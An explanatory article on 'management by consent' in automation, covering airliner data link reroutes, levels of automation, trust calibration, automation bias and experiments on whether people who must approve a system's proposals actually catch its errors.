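# Automation that acts only with human permission, and its effects on trust

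## What does it mean for automation to wait for permission?

Under management by consent, an automated system proposes an action and carries it out only after a person approves it. The term is used in research on aircraft cockpits, but the arrangement also occurs in weapons control, medicine, cars, public administration and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Under the main alternative, management by exception, the system acts unless a person objects. Engineers often choose consent because they want a person to catch the system's mistakes. Much of the research therefore examines what people look at before approving an action and how far they trust the system.

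### One request from start to finish

Air traffic controllers in the United States can send an airliner's crew a new route by text message instead of reading it out over the radio, through a service called Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC). L3Harris' *Pilot Handbook U.S. Domestic Controller/Pilot Datalink Communication (CPDLC) Operations* (2026) gives the example of a flight from Memphis to Atlanta whose old route runs through waypoints (named points on the map) such as KERMI and RUSSA, and whose new route runs through SELPH and NEWBB. On some aircraft the clearance appears only as the words "CLEARED ROUTE CLEARANCE", and a pilot must press LOAD to see the new route on the map. The flight management system, the computer that stores the route and steers the aircraft along it, then has the new route ready and waits. The *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* uses the word "pending"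 for data from the ground that await the crew's action.

The cycle that leads to this point starts with sensing. Ground equipment shows the controller where the traffic is, and the aircraft's instruments supply its position, speed and fuel. A human controller then chooses the route, and software encodes it as a proposal. In many other consent systems software also chooses the action, but the pilot's position is much the same either way because the proposal arrives finished. The display shows the crew the proposal with any attached explanation, which for a reroute that serves traffic management is only "TRAFFIC MANAGEMENT REROUTE". The ground system also attaches the changed part of the route in plain text so that the crew can compare it with the loaded version.

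The human check has the most steps. L3Harris advises two-pilot crews to read the message silently and separately before they agree on what it means. NAV CANADA, which runs Canada's air navigation, divides the crew's work into reading, loading, reviewing and responding in its *GOLD reroute procedures* (2026). During the review, the pilots look at the map to check that the route is complete, that its waypoints are in the right order and that it has no gaps they cannot resolve. They also judge whether weather and fuel allow the route. The computer checks the route when loading it, but only for whether the format fits its navigation database. If a waypoint's coordinates do not match those of the database waypoint with the same name, some avionics create a new point at the wrong place, and the aircraft flies towards it.

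The crew authorise the new route with two presses, one to activate it in the flight management system and one to send the controller a reply of ACCEPT or WILCO ("will comply"). They can instead reply REJECT or UNABLE and attach one of two reasons, weather or performance, but they must explain any other reason by voice. If they need longer, they can reply STANDBY, though this does not stop the timer that alerts the controller to a missing answer. The aircraft then executes the change by turning onto the new route. The crew get feedback from the map and instruments, and the controller gets it from the reply and the aircraft's track.

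People can approve an action and then fail to carry it out. NAV CANADA describes crews who replied WILCO ("will comply") and then forgot to activate the route, or discovered only afterwards that they could not fly it. Several airlines therefore tell their pilots to load, review and activate a route before they reply. In January 2026 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, issued a notice about similar problems on flights over the North Atlantic, *Failure to Promptly/Correctly Load Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) Route Uplinks*. The control centre at Gander, in Canada, had begun to send routes by data link in December 2024 and soon saw a significant increase in routes that crews loaded late or incorrectly. Gander asks crews to confirm the assigned route about five minutes after each WILCO, but some crews answered that question, too, before they had loaded the full route. The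 FAA also had to remind pilots that "CLEARED ROUTE CLEARANCE" announces a new route and does not confirm the one they filed. These incidents show that a WILCO reply can be weak evidence that the crew understood the route.

### Ten levels of automation

Researchers usually place such a system among its alternatives using a scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles and the arms and sensors mounted on them. Later authors mostly print a condensed version of the scale, as Dekker and Woods do in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), a study of future air traffic control. The condensed version is as follows:

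| Level | What the automation does | Common name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything | Manual control |
| 2 | Lists all the options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one option, which the person may carry out | Suggestion or advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Management by consent |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Timed veto, a form of management by exception |
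| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the person on request | |
| 9 | Acts, then informs the person if its own program calls for it | |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, whatever the person wants | Full autonomy |

The person has the final say at both level 4 and level 5, but at level 5 the automation does the work that follows the decision. A pilot who hears a route over the radio must type it in, one waypoint at a time. A pilot who receives it by data link can approve the whole route with a few presses. L3Harris recommends the loading function because it reduces typing errors. But typing also made the pilot go through the route, and without it only discipline and good procedures make the pilot read it.

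Levels 5 and 6 differ in what the system does when the person doesn't respond. If the person is busy, asleep or confused, a level 5 system does nothing, while a level 6 system acts. Neither response is safe in every setting, since a missed descent can be as serious as an unwanted one.

The scale ranks systems by who decides and who acts, but the distance between levels has no fixed size. It also leaves out the mental work of supervision. Dekker and Woods point out that the list doesn't address how a person should decide when to step in and when to back off. The demands on the person who approves can differ greatly between two systems at level 5, depending on how much there is to check and how much time the person has.

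### Consent and exception in the cockpit

Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, gave an early and influential definition of management by consent in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). The pilot gives the automation its goals and it then works by itself, but it needs the pilot's consent before it begins each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. His example was the Airbus A320, whose computer would not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an enabling action. Billings knew of no earlier case in aircraft automation.

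He placed consent on a continuum from direct manual control to autonomous operation, between management by delegation and management by exception. In management by delegation, the pilot hands the autopilot a specific job, such as holding a heading. In management by exception, the automation can perform everything the mission requires and does so unless the pilot objects. The flight management systems of his day already worked by exception for long stretches, without a countdown or a prompt. Level 6, which sets a fixed time for a veto, is therefore only one version of management by exception.

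Billings also noticed that "consent", defined loosely enough, could cover almost any automation. Older airliners, for example, have yaw dampers, which steady the aircraft's nose. Because the pilot can switch a damper off, one could argue that it runs by consent for as long as the pilot leaves it on. In the narrower and more useful sense, the system stops before an action, and a person has to do something for it to go ahead.

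Management by exception has older roots in factories and offices. Dekker and Woods trace it to management writers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, including Frederick Taylor, who advised in 1911 that a manager should receive only condensed reports in which an assistant had already marked the exceptions. In the 1970s, engineers adopted the idea and replaced the assistant with a computer. The purpose was to save the supervisor's attention. Billings, by contrast, wanted consent because he worried that pilots of highly automated aircraft had too little to do. He hoped that regular requests would keep them involved and aware of what the automation was about to do. He expected consent to matter more as "smart" decision-making systems arrived, because requiring it would be one way to watch them during a long trial period. But the consent had to be informed, and he thought that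 human factors researchers still had to find out how to keep it from becoming perfunctory.

### What the person never sees

Giving a whole system a single level of automation hides differences between the stages of its task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A system that looks like level 5 because it asks before acting may already have selected which facts to collect, which to discard and how to rank the rest. The person then still controls the last step but has lost most control over the earlier ones.

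The Atlanta reroute works this way. The crew can reject the route, but they have only three words in place of the controller's picture of the traffic that led to it. They do have their own information, such as the fuel on board and the storm on the weather radar. Their approval adds safety mainly where their information differs from the controller's.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022) describes an experiment in which participants supervised four simulated drones that looked for soldiers. Participants had to mark each soldier as friend, enemy or neither, under conditions called manual, advice, consent and veto. In the consent condition, the agent had already selected a label, which the participant could confirm or change. Even in the manual condition, the agents detected soldiers, took the pictures and placed a notification in the participant's queue. Participants could also take their own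 pictures, but a soldier the agents missed produced no notification and so nothing to approve or reject, which means that a person using such a system can answer every request correctly and still fail at the task.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* summarises a suggestion by Parasuraman and colleagues that high automation can suit collecting and analysing information, but that decisions and actions should stay at lower levels of automation where the risks are high. This advice is sensible and describes many consent systems in use. It also means that the person who approves a high-risk action will often judge it on evidence selected by the same system that proposed it. If that selection is faulty, the proposal and the evidence for it will both be wrong but will still agree with each other.

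### Trust and reliance

How carefully someone checks a proposal depends partly on trust. The standard account, John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person faces uncertainty and is vulnerable to the result. A pilot would not need to trust the loading function if verifying every coordinate took no effort, or if the pilot had nothing to lose from an error.

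Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour, such as pressing ACCEPT without looking at the map. Trust makes reliance more likely, but people also rely on automation for other reasons. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites a 2004 study by Biros and colleagues in which a heavy workload led people to use automation even when their trust in it was low. People can also trust automation without relying on it, as when a pilot who trusts the system checks every route because the airline's procedures require it. Researchers who study both therefore have to measure them separately. The drone experiment used a questionnaire to measure trust and counted the pictures that participants took for themselves, which the researchers treated as a sign of distrust.

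Lee and See name three kinds of information on which people base their trust. *Performance* is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been so far. *Process* is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are now using it for that. A pilot may trust the loading function because it has never failed her (performance), because she knows it reads from a database and understands where that can go wrong (process), or because she believes its makers designed it only to prevent typing errors (purpose). Trust based on performance alone is fragile because a long run of correct proposals strongly supports it but gives little warning about the unusual case.

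Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust a system too much rely on it where they should not, and people who trust it too little refuse help they need. Lee and See add that trust should also vary with the system's reliability from one function or situation to another. Suppose a system is always right in nine-tenths of its cases and right 80 percent of the time in the remaining tenth, so that its overall reliability is 98 percent. A person who trusts it at 98 percent throughout is right on average, but will check too little in the cases where a fifth of the proposals are wrong. For anyone who answers approval requests, telling these cases apart matters more than having a correct general impression, because it lets them direct their limited attention to the proposals most likely to be wrong.

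### Errors caught and errors approved

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's proposal without looking for evidence against it, or despite such evidence. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list it among several biases that weaken human oversight. They also name anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Systems that ask for consent usually invite anchoring because they present a proposal before the person has made a judgement.

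According to Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, pilots of highly automated aircraft have moved from a general scan of their instruments to checking particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This works well unless the system does something extra. For example, on some flight management computers, changing the landing runway also deletes the altitude limits along the descent. Pilots do not expect the deletion, so they often do not look for it.

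To tell whether a person's approval does any good, researchers need to know whether the person accepted or rejected wrong proposals as well as right ones. There are four possible results: accepting a right proposal, rejecting a right proposal, accepting a wrong proposal, and rejecting a wrong proposal.

| | The person approves | The person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The proposal is right** | Correct approval | False rejection |
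| **The proposal is wrong** | Missed error | Caught error |

The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that the person rejects. The false rejection rate is the share of right proposals that the person rejects. Both are needed because anyone can reach a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything.

When errors are rare, the overall share of correct answers can be a very misleading measure of how well someone reviews requests. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are wrong. Someone who approves all of them without reading is correct 98 percent of the time but catches no errors. A more careful person catches 15 of the 20 errors, or 75 percent, and falsely rejects 49 of the 980 right proposals, or 5 percent. This person gives only 946 correct answers, compared with the careless person's 980, and 49 of their 64 rejections are mistakes. Whether the careful review is worthwhile depends on how much harm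 a missed error does compared with a false rejection. It is clearly worthwhile if a missed error means a crash, but may not be if it means a misfiled document.

A missed error does not by itself prove automation bias. If a flight computer loads the wrong coordinates for a familiar waypoint name and displays only the name, the crew may check carefully and still notice nothing wrong. To demonstrate bias, experimenters have to show that the person had access to evidence of the error, or that the same people do better without first seeing a computer's proposal.

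The case for consent rests on an assumption about this table's bottom row: that a person who must say yes will check first, and will therefore catch errors that would otherwise go through. This is plausible because a request interrupts the person at the right moment and names the action in question. But the person has to look, the display has to contain what would reveal the error, there has to be time to find it, and the person has to be willing to refuse. Requiring a key press guarantees none of these. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight. Researchers have tested the assumption with Boeing 757 pilots in a simulator, and programmers now rely on it whenever a coding agent asks whether it may run a command.

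## Does having the final say make people trust the system more?

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots and found that they strongly preferred management by consent, in which automation asks first, to management by exception or full automation. The reason pilots gave most often was control. They leaned more towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. Many also had reason to be wary of automation. It had surprised 78.2 percent of them at some point, and substantial numbers said that overriding it was too difficult, too easy or both.

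Olson defines an automation surprise as an event in which people lose track of what the automation is doing and it then does something they did not intend. One of his examples is the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan. The copilot had accidentally engaged a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots kept trying to land, did not work out what was opposing them, and could not override the autopilot by pushing against the controls. The aircraft pitched up almost vertically, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Accidents like this help explain why pilots would put control first.

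But people may prefer to be asked because they distrust the system, so this preference is not a measure of trust. A homeowner may tell a builder to clear every purchase with her because she doubts his judgement. The shift towards management by exception doesn't necessarily show trust either, since a pilot, or a programmer who switches off a coding agent's approval requests, may simply be too busy to answer.

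Experiments that give some people control over a system and withhold it from others show that control makes people much more willing to use the system. The evidence that it makes them trust the system more is weaker.

### A little control goes a long way

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for ways to reduce people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it predicts better than a person does. In their first experiment, 288 people estimated how 20 American high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student, and earned more money for accurate estimates. They could choose to use a statistical model's estimates instead, knowing that it was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Of those who had to use the model's estimates unchanged or not at all, 32 percent chose the model, compared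 with 76 percent of those who could adjust each estimate by up to 10 points. A third group could overrule the model completely for ten of the 20 students, the closest of these three conditions to a right of refusal, and 73 percent of them chose it.

The amount of control people had hardly mattered, as long as they had some. In a second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, 47 percent chose the model when they could not change its estimates, 71 percent when they could adjust them by 10 points, and 68 percent when they could adjust them by only 2. People seem to have wanted some say, even though a 2-point adjustment could do little to correct errors that averaged 17.5 points.

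Participants in both experiments also rated their confidence in the model, and Dietvorst and colleagues found no notable differences between the groups. Control made people far more willing to rely on the model but did not clearly raise their trust in it. In a further experiment, control had almost as large an effect when the estimates came from another person. The freedom to make small adjustments raised the share of people who chose an algorithm's estimates from 46 to 69 percent, and the share who chose another person's estimates from 21 to 41 percent.

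A third experiment gives better evidence of a change in trust, because its 818 participants worked with the model for a round before they judged it. Some had to accept its estimates, while others could adjust them. Everyone then learned how far off the first ten estimates had been and picked a method for ten more. Of those who could adjust the estimates in the first round, 30 percent chose to use the model with no changes in the second, compared with 12 percent of those who could not. They also had more confidence in the model relative to their confidence in themselves. However, part of the difference may come from what people learned about their own accuracy, because those who had to accept the model's estimates made none of their own and so did not see how poor theirs could be.

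Greater reliance on the model helped in this task. In the second round, people who used their own estimates were wrong by 24.5 points on average, those who used the model alone by 18.2, and those who adjusted it by up to 10 points by 17.9. But the effect does not depend on the model being good, and the same willingness to rely on it would do harm if the model were worse than the person.

Later experiments have repeated the main result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. Of those who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9 percent chose to use the model, compared with 51.1 percent of those who could not. Some participants also saw charts of how each factor affected the model's predictions. Of these, 63.9 percent chose the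 model, compared with 60.2 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a smaller effect when 292 people chose between estimates from an algorithm and equally accurate ones from another person. People who had to accept the estimate unchanged chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time, and being allowed to adjust it added 7 percentage points. It also raised people's confidence in the estimates they submitted from 41 to 48 out of 100. This extra confidence was misplaced, since their adjustments made the estimates less accurate and they were least likely to change the ones that were furthest off.

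The participants in these experiments were mostly students and online workers, and they decided only once or a few times whether to use a model. A pilot or controller under management by consent has to judge each proposal as it arrives.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, describes an experiment that comes closer to this. Sixteen air traffic controllers from Shannon, in Ireland, first resolved simulated conflicts between aircraft by hand. In the fourth week of the study they saw the same conflicts again, this time with what they took to be automated advice. Half of the advice was the controller's own earlier solutions, and the other half was colleagues' different but workable solutions to the same conflicts. The researchers disguised the repeated traffic by rotating it and renaming its entry and exit points, and the controllers said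 afterwards that they had not recognised their own work.

The controllers accepted 75.0 percent of the solutions they had produced themselves a few weeks earlier and 56.6 percent of their colleagues'. They took an average of 4.9 seconds to respond to their own and 5.9 seconds to respond to their colleagues'. People are evidently more willing to approve a proposal that resembles what they would have done, though the controllers still rejected a quarter of their own solutions.

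The experiment had no condition in which controllers believed that the advice came from a person, so this result does not establish that they were prejudiced against machines. Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for other explanations in a 2015 follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. One was that people do not always solve the same problem in the same way. When the controllers met one conflict four times, most were consistent in their broad strategy, such as whether to send an aircraft in front of the other or behind it, but less consistent in details such as which aircraft to turn and in which direction. A controller may therefore reject an old solution because she would now choose another.

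The researchers also told five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a fellow controller and some from automation. In questionnaires, the controllers rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. This hints at some bias against the machine, but it did not show in their behaviour, as they accepted 19 of the 20 proposals regardless of the stated source.

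Acceptance this high is a reason to doubt that approvals show trust. Two of the controllers said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. At Shannon, acceptance rose from 57.0 percent in light traffic to 74.6 percent in heavy traffic, and Westin suspects that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate what they approved.

The Shannon experiment also compared consent with exception. If the controller did not answer within 15 seconds, the advice lapsed in the consent trials, while the system carried it out in the exception trials. Westin detected no difference in the results, but the controllers usually answered within five or six seconds, so they rarely reached the time limit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether consent itself makes people more accepting.

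### How consent changes the evidence for trust

People learn how far to trust a system partly from its record, and management by consent changes the record they see. The result of an approved proposal may show whether it was right, but a rejected proposal is never carried out, so people seldom learn whether they were right to reject it. They may also fail to notice an error they approved, and so count it as a success. Olson points out that navigation data entered before an aircraft leaves the gate may not affect the flight until many hours later. By then, the crew may find it hard to connect a problem with the entry that caused it.

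A reviewer who misses errors can overestimate how reliable a system is. Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. The reviewer rejects none of the right ones and notices only one error in five, either before approving it or afterwards. She knows of 10 errors and counts the other 40 as successes, so she thinks the system is 99 percent reliable when it is 95 percent reliable. Another 1,000 proposals with the same results would leave her with the same wrong estimate and more apparent evidence for it.

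A second reviewer starts out distrusting the same system. He rejects 30 of the 50 wrong proposals but also 200 of the right ones. Because the system never carries out those 200, he never learns that they would have worked. If he counts every rejection as an error avoided, he will think the system is 77 percent reliable.

| Invented example: 1,000 proposals, 95% right | Trusting reviewer | Distrustful reviewer |
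|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals noticed, out of 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Right proposals rejected, out of 950 | 0 | 200 |
| Proposals the reviewer believes were wrong | 10 | 230 |
| How reliable the system seems | 99% | 77% |

Both impressions can reinforce themselves. As the trusting reviewer grows more confident, she may check less. If she then notices only one error in ten, the system will seem to have improved to 99.5 percent, even though it hasn't changed. She may also take the errors she caught as proof that she would catch any error, and so overestimate her own supervision too. The distrustful reviewer may reject more and more, and so see fewer successes that might change his mind.

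The visibility of errors also affects which system people prefer. A second system that was wrong 2 percent of the time, but always obviously, would seem 98 percent reliable. The trusting reviewer would rank it below the first system, even though it makes fewer than half as many errors.

Westin and colleagues describe a similar trap for new automation, in which controllers may not use a machine until they trust it, and may not trust it until they have used it enough. They suggest that a new system could start by solving problems in each controller's own style, then move gradually to better solutions once the controller has accepted it. This might break the cycle, but Westin warns that a system that imitates its user can gain trust regardless of how well it performs.

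### What experiments have tested

The best-supported part of this account is that people need to see results to calibrate their trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their first experiment, 123 students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer, which was sometimes false. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, the model always disagreed with the student. It persuaded 95 percent of the students for whom it had been right on all four earlier questions, but still persuaded 61 percent of those for whom it had been wrong on all four.

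Feedback helped, but most students still followed the model after four failures in a row. Without feedback, people could not tell helpful models from unhelpful ones. Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people who learned the correct answers followed consistently helpful models 67 percent of the time and consistently unhelpful ones 21 percent of the time. People who did not learn the answers followed them 38 and 48 percent of the time, respectively. An approver who never sees how approved actions turn out is in much the same position, although a real system would rarely be wrong every time.

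Even with good feedback, the students were unsure why the model failed. Those who had worked with the consistently wrong model knew it was often wrong, but they thought its mistakes were about as likely to be accidental as to result from someone telling it to mislead them. In Lee and See's terms, they had learned about the model's performance but not its purpose.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports an experiment in which people made a series of predictions with an AI adviser. Those who saw the outcomes followed the adviser more over time, but less when it had just performed poorly. Neither trend appeared among those who did not see the outcomes. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which such feedback can fail: people's stated beliefs about the AI do not change, they change too little, or they change while reliance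 stays the same. For example, a reviewer who discovers a missed error might lower her opinion of the system but go on approving as before.

Research on memory suggests that real people would keep count as the two invented reviewers do. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* reports three experiments in which people saw only some of the outcomes. The results suggest that they remembered the unseen outcomes as whatever they had thought most likely. A reviewer who rejects a proposal because it looks wrong would therefore remember it as wrong, and one who approves a proposal and hears nothing more would remember it as right.

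This is not always harmful. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, found that people who learned a simple decision task from selective and biased feedback performed no worse as a result. They appeared to fill the gaps from their general knowledge of the task. The harm may depend on how good the person's judgement already is, which would reconcile this finding with the invented example. A pilot who is usually right to reject a route loses little by assuming that every rejection was right, but a novice who assumes the same may keep repeating a mistake.

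None of these experiments followed people who approved a system's actions for months and experienced the consequences, so it remains an inference that misplaced trust or distrust reinforces itself under management by consent. Jones and colleagues found that people tended to rely heavily on language models from the start and became more sceptical only when they saw evidence of errors. In one experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent of the time. This suggests that too much trust is probably a more common danger than too little for people who approve the actions of current AI agents, and errors that nobody notices do not reduce that trust.

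## Do people notice the errors they are asked to approve?

Professional pilots often miss the errors they are asked to approve. In an earlier survey, Olson and Sarter had found that pilots preferred management by consent because it kept them in control. Their 2001 paper, *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, describes an experiment in which 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that gave the pilots a reason to refuse the proposed action or to step in. The pilots often failed to detect the conflict, and the automation went ahead.

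The conflicts could arise in two places. Sometimes the clearance itself was a bad one, and sometimes the clearance was acceptable but the automation carried it out badly. An earlier conference paper on the research, Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, divides these goal conflicts and implementation conflicts further:

| Conflict | What goes wrong | Example |
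|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The clearance breaks a regulation or another limit on the flight | Invented: a clearance asks for more speed than the route allows |
| Impossible goal | The clearance does not fit the aircraft's current state | A clearance to "descend" names an altitude above the aircraft |
| Automation does less than expected | It carries out only part of the clearance | Invented: the computer loads a route without one of its altitude limits |
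| Automation does more than expected | It adds an action of its own | The computer changes the runway and also deletes the altitude limits |
| Automation does the task differently | It reaches the goal in a way the pilot did not intend | Invented: the aircraft starts its descent much later than the pilot planned |

The researchers varied the time pressure and whether the display showed clearances as text or graphics. Olson argues elsewhere that people can judge a descent path more easily from a drawing than from numbers, which they have to combine in their heads. The researchers also varied gating, their term for the transfer of a clearance from the message into the aircraft's computers.

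Olson reports that pilots whose system loaded clearances automatically knew less about the current state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice when a clearance to descend named an altitude above them. Anyone who knows the aircraft's altitude can see that such an instruction is impossible, but a pilot who does not have to enter the new altitude has one less reason to compare it with the current one. When the aircraft then climbed, some pilots reacted late or looked for a fault in the autopilot, which was correctly flying to the altitude in the clearance. A designer who adds automatic loading therefore needs to give the pilot some other reason to compare the two altitudes.

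### When the automation does more than expected

Pilots did worse on implementation conflicts than on goal conflicts, and were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter concluded from the pilots' performance and their comments while working that the pilots had trouble predicting what the system would do, and that it gave them poor feedback about what it was doing.

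The pilots mainly checked for what they expected, which helps explain why additions were the hardest errors to catch. Suppose a pilot asks the flight computer to change the runway and add a speed limit. If the computer leaves out the speed limit, she has a good chance of noticing because she will look for it. If it makes both changes but also deletes an altitude restriction, which she didn't request, everything she looks for is in place and she has no reason to check the part of the display that shows the error.

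The computer deletes the altitude limits when the runway changes because the change often means landing in the opposite direction, which makes the old descent plan useless. The computer cannot prompt the pilot to confirm this, so its designers had to assume that it is always true. The assumption is wrong when the controller only moves the aircraft to a parallel runway. The controller still expects the crew to meet the old altitude limits, but the computer no longer contains them. Unless the pilot notices, the aircraft may miss an altitude that the controller assigned.

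A pilot could confirm the new runway three times without learning that the limits are missing. She needs either to know that this computer deletes them or to see a display that draws attention to every change. The same problem arises whenever a request describes the main action but omits its side effects. For example, a person who approves a change to one file may not think to check whether the program also altered another.

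Pilots learn how an automated system behaves through training and experience, but Olson found that pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft type were less likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the automated data link system than those with either fewer or more hours. He suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet gained enough experience to make up for it. This is plausible, but the sample of 30 pilots leaves few in each band of experience, so the exact range deserves little weight. A safer conclusion is that a pilot can be qualified and fairly practised on an aircraft and still have a poor idea of what its automation will do.

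Olson's doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), reports that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation also contributed to poor detection. A pilot who assumes that controllers issue sound clearances has less reason to question one. The second finding is surprising if one expects distrust to make people more vigilant. Pilots who distrusted the automation may also have understood it less well, and so been unable to predict its actions. Distrust may make a person uneasy about a proposal without helping them find what is wrong with it.

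Simply trusting the system less may not be enough for an approver, because a data link clearance involves trust in at least the controller who chose the action and the equipment that will carry it out. A pilot can trust either one too much, and the evidence that would reveal a bad clearance differs from the evidence that would reveal a bad implementation.

### Looking at an error without seeing it

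Nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened the flight computer page that showed one of the errors still missed it, according to Olson. He blames the layout, which filled the page with similar-looking numbers. The computer also shows only a small part of its data at a time, so pilots have to realise that they need a piece of information, remember which page holds it, and then find it on that page.

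To catch an error, a pilot must open the right page and then notice the error there. If 60 percent of pilots open the page and three-quarters of those notice the error, the catch rate is 45 percent. A rule that made every pilot open the page would raise the rate to 75 percent at best, and only a clearer page could raise it further. An airline that counted page openings as checks would overestimate how thorough its pilots were.

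Time pressure makes each step harder, and it significantly reduced the pilots' ability to detect problems with how the automation carried out clearances. Olson cites a research review which found that people deciding under time pressure use less information or use it more superficially, give more weight to the sources they consider most important, and tend to stick to one strategy. A pilot who already checks only for what she expects to see therefore becomes even less likely to check for anything else. Crews also receive many route and altitude changes during descents, so requests tend to arrive when there is least time to examine them.

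Because the displays were hard to read, the pilots' misses do not show how much automation bias was at work.

### Advice that the instruments contradict

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that could better isolate automation bias because it compared people who had a computer's help with people who did not. Eighty students performed some simulated flying tasks on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and responded when any gauge entered a red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail to report an event or give faulty information, but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

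There were 100 events. The aid failed to report six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not report | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

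The first row is strong evidence of automation bias. Both groups saw the same six events on the same instruments, and the people without an aid noticed nearly all of them. The second row is closer to management by consent, because the aid proposed an action and the person had to press a button to carry it out. People followed almost two-thirds of the wrong instructions, even though the instruments contradicted those instructions. Only one participant followed none, and 23.1 percent followed all six.

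Participants relied on the aid even when they had better evidence in front of them, although they underrated its accuracy. On average, they estimated that it reported events 81 percent of the time and that 82 percent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 percent for each. A researcher who used a questionnaire to measure only their opinion of the aid would have concluded that they were healthily sceptical of it.

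Skitka considers two explanations for why people follow a computer's wrong instructions. They may act without looking for other evidence, or they may notice the evidence and give it less weight than the computer's message. Reminding people to check the gauges before they approve an action might help those who never looked, but would do little for those who saw the gauges and decided that the computer must be right.

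The aid was still useful overall. With it, people gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If people had kept responding the same way, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five. But this calculation treats every event as equally important. If the events the aid got wrong had been the dangerous ones, its users could have had more accidents even though they gave more correct responses overall.

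Requiring approval can help only when the aid gives a wrong instruction. It does nothing about events the aid fails to report, such as the soldiers that the agents missed in the drone experiment. People who have grown used to waiting for prompts may also overlook events they would otherwise have noticed. These effects may be larger or smaller in practice, since the participants were students earning course credit and no real aircraft was at risk.

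### A poor plan shown to experienced pilots

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot had to decide how to change an aircraft's route in response to bad weather, using a computer that displayed maps, forecasts and fuel estimates.

The researchers divided the pilots among three versions of the system. In the first, pilots sketched their own routes and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival times. The second also let them set limits, such as no more than light turbulence, and ask for the shortest route within them. The third, the most automated, had both tools and also suggested a new route as soon as it detected a problem. It most resembled management by consent, because the computer proposed a route before the pilot had begun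 to plan.

The pilots' remarks in the first case show what can change when the computer proposes a route before the pilot has thought of one. A line of thunderstorms lay across the planned route. One pilot, using the sketching version, drew one route to the north and one to the south, then moved the southern one further out in case the storm drifted beyond its forecast position. A second pilot, whose version let him state limits, looked at the radar first and decided to go north. When the computer produced a northern route, he could compare it with his own plan. He said it looked "like about what I would have in mind", and then checked it for turbulence. A third pilot, using the most automated version, started by evaluating the computer's northern route.

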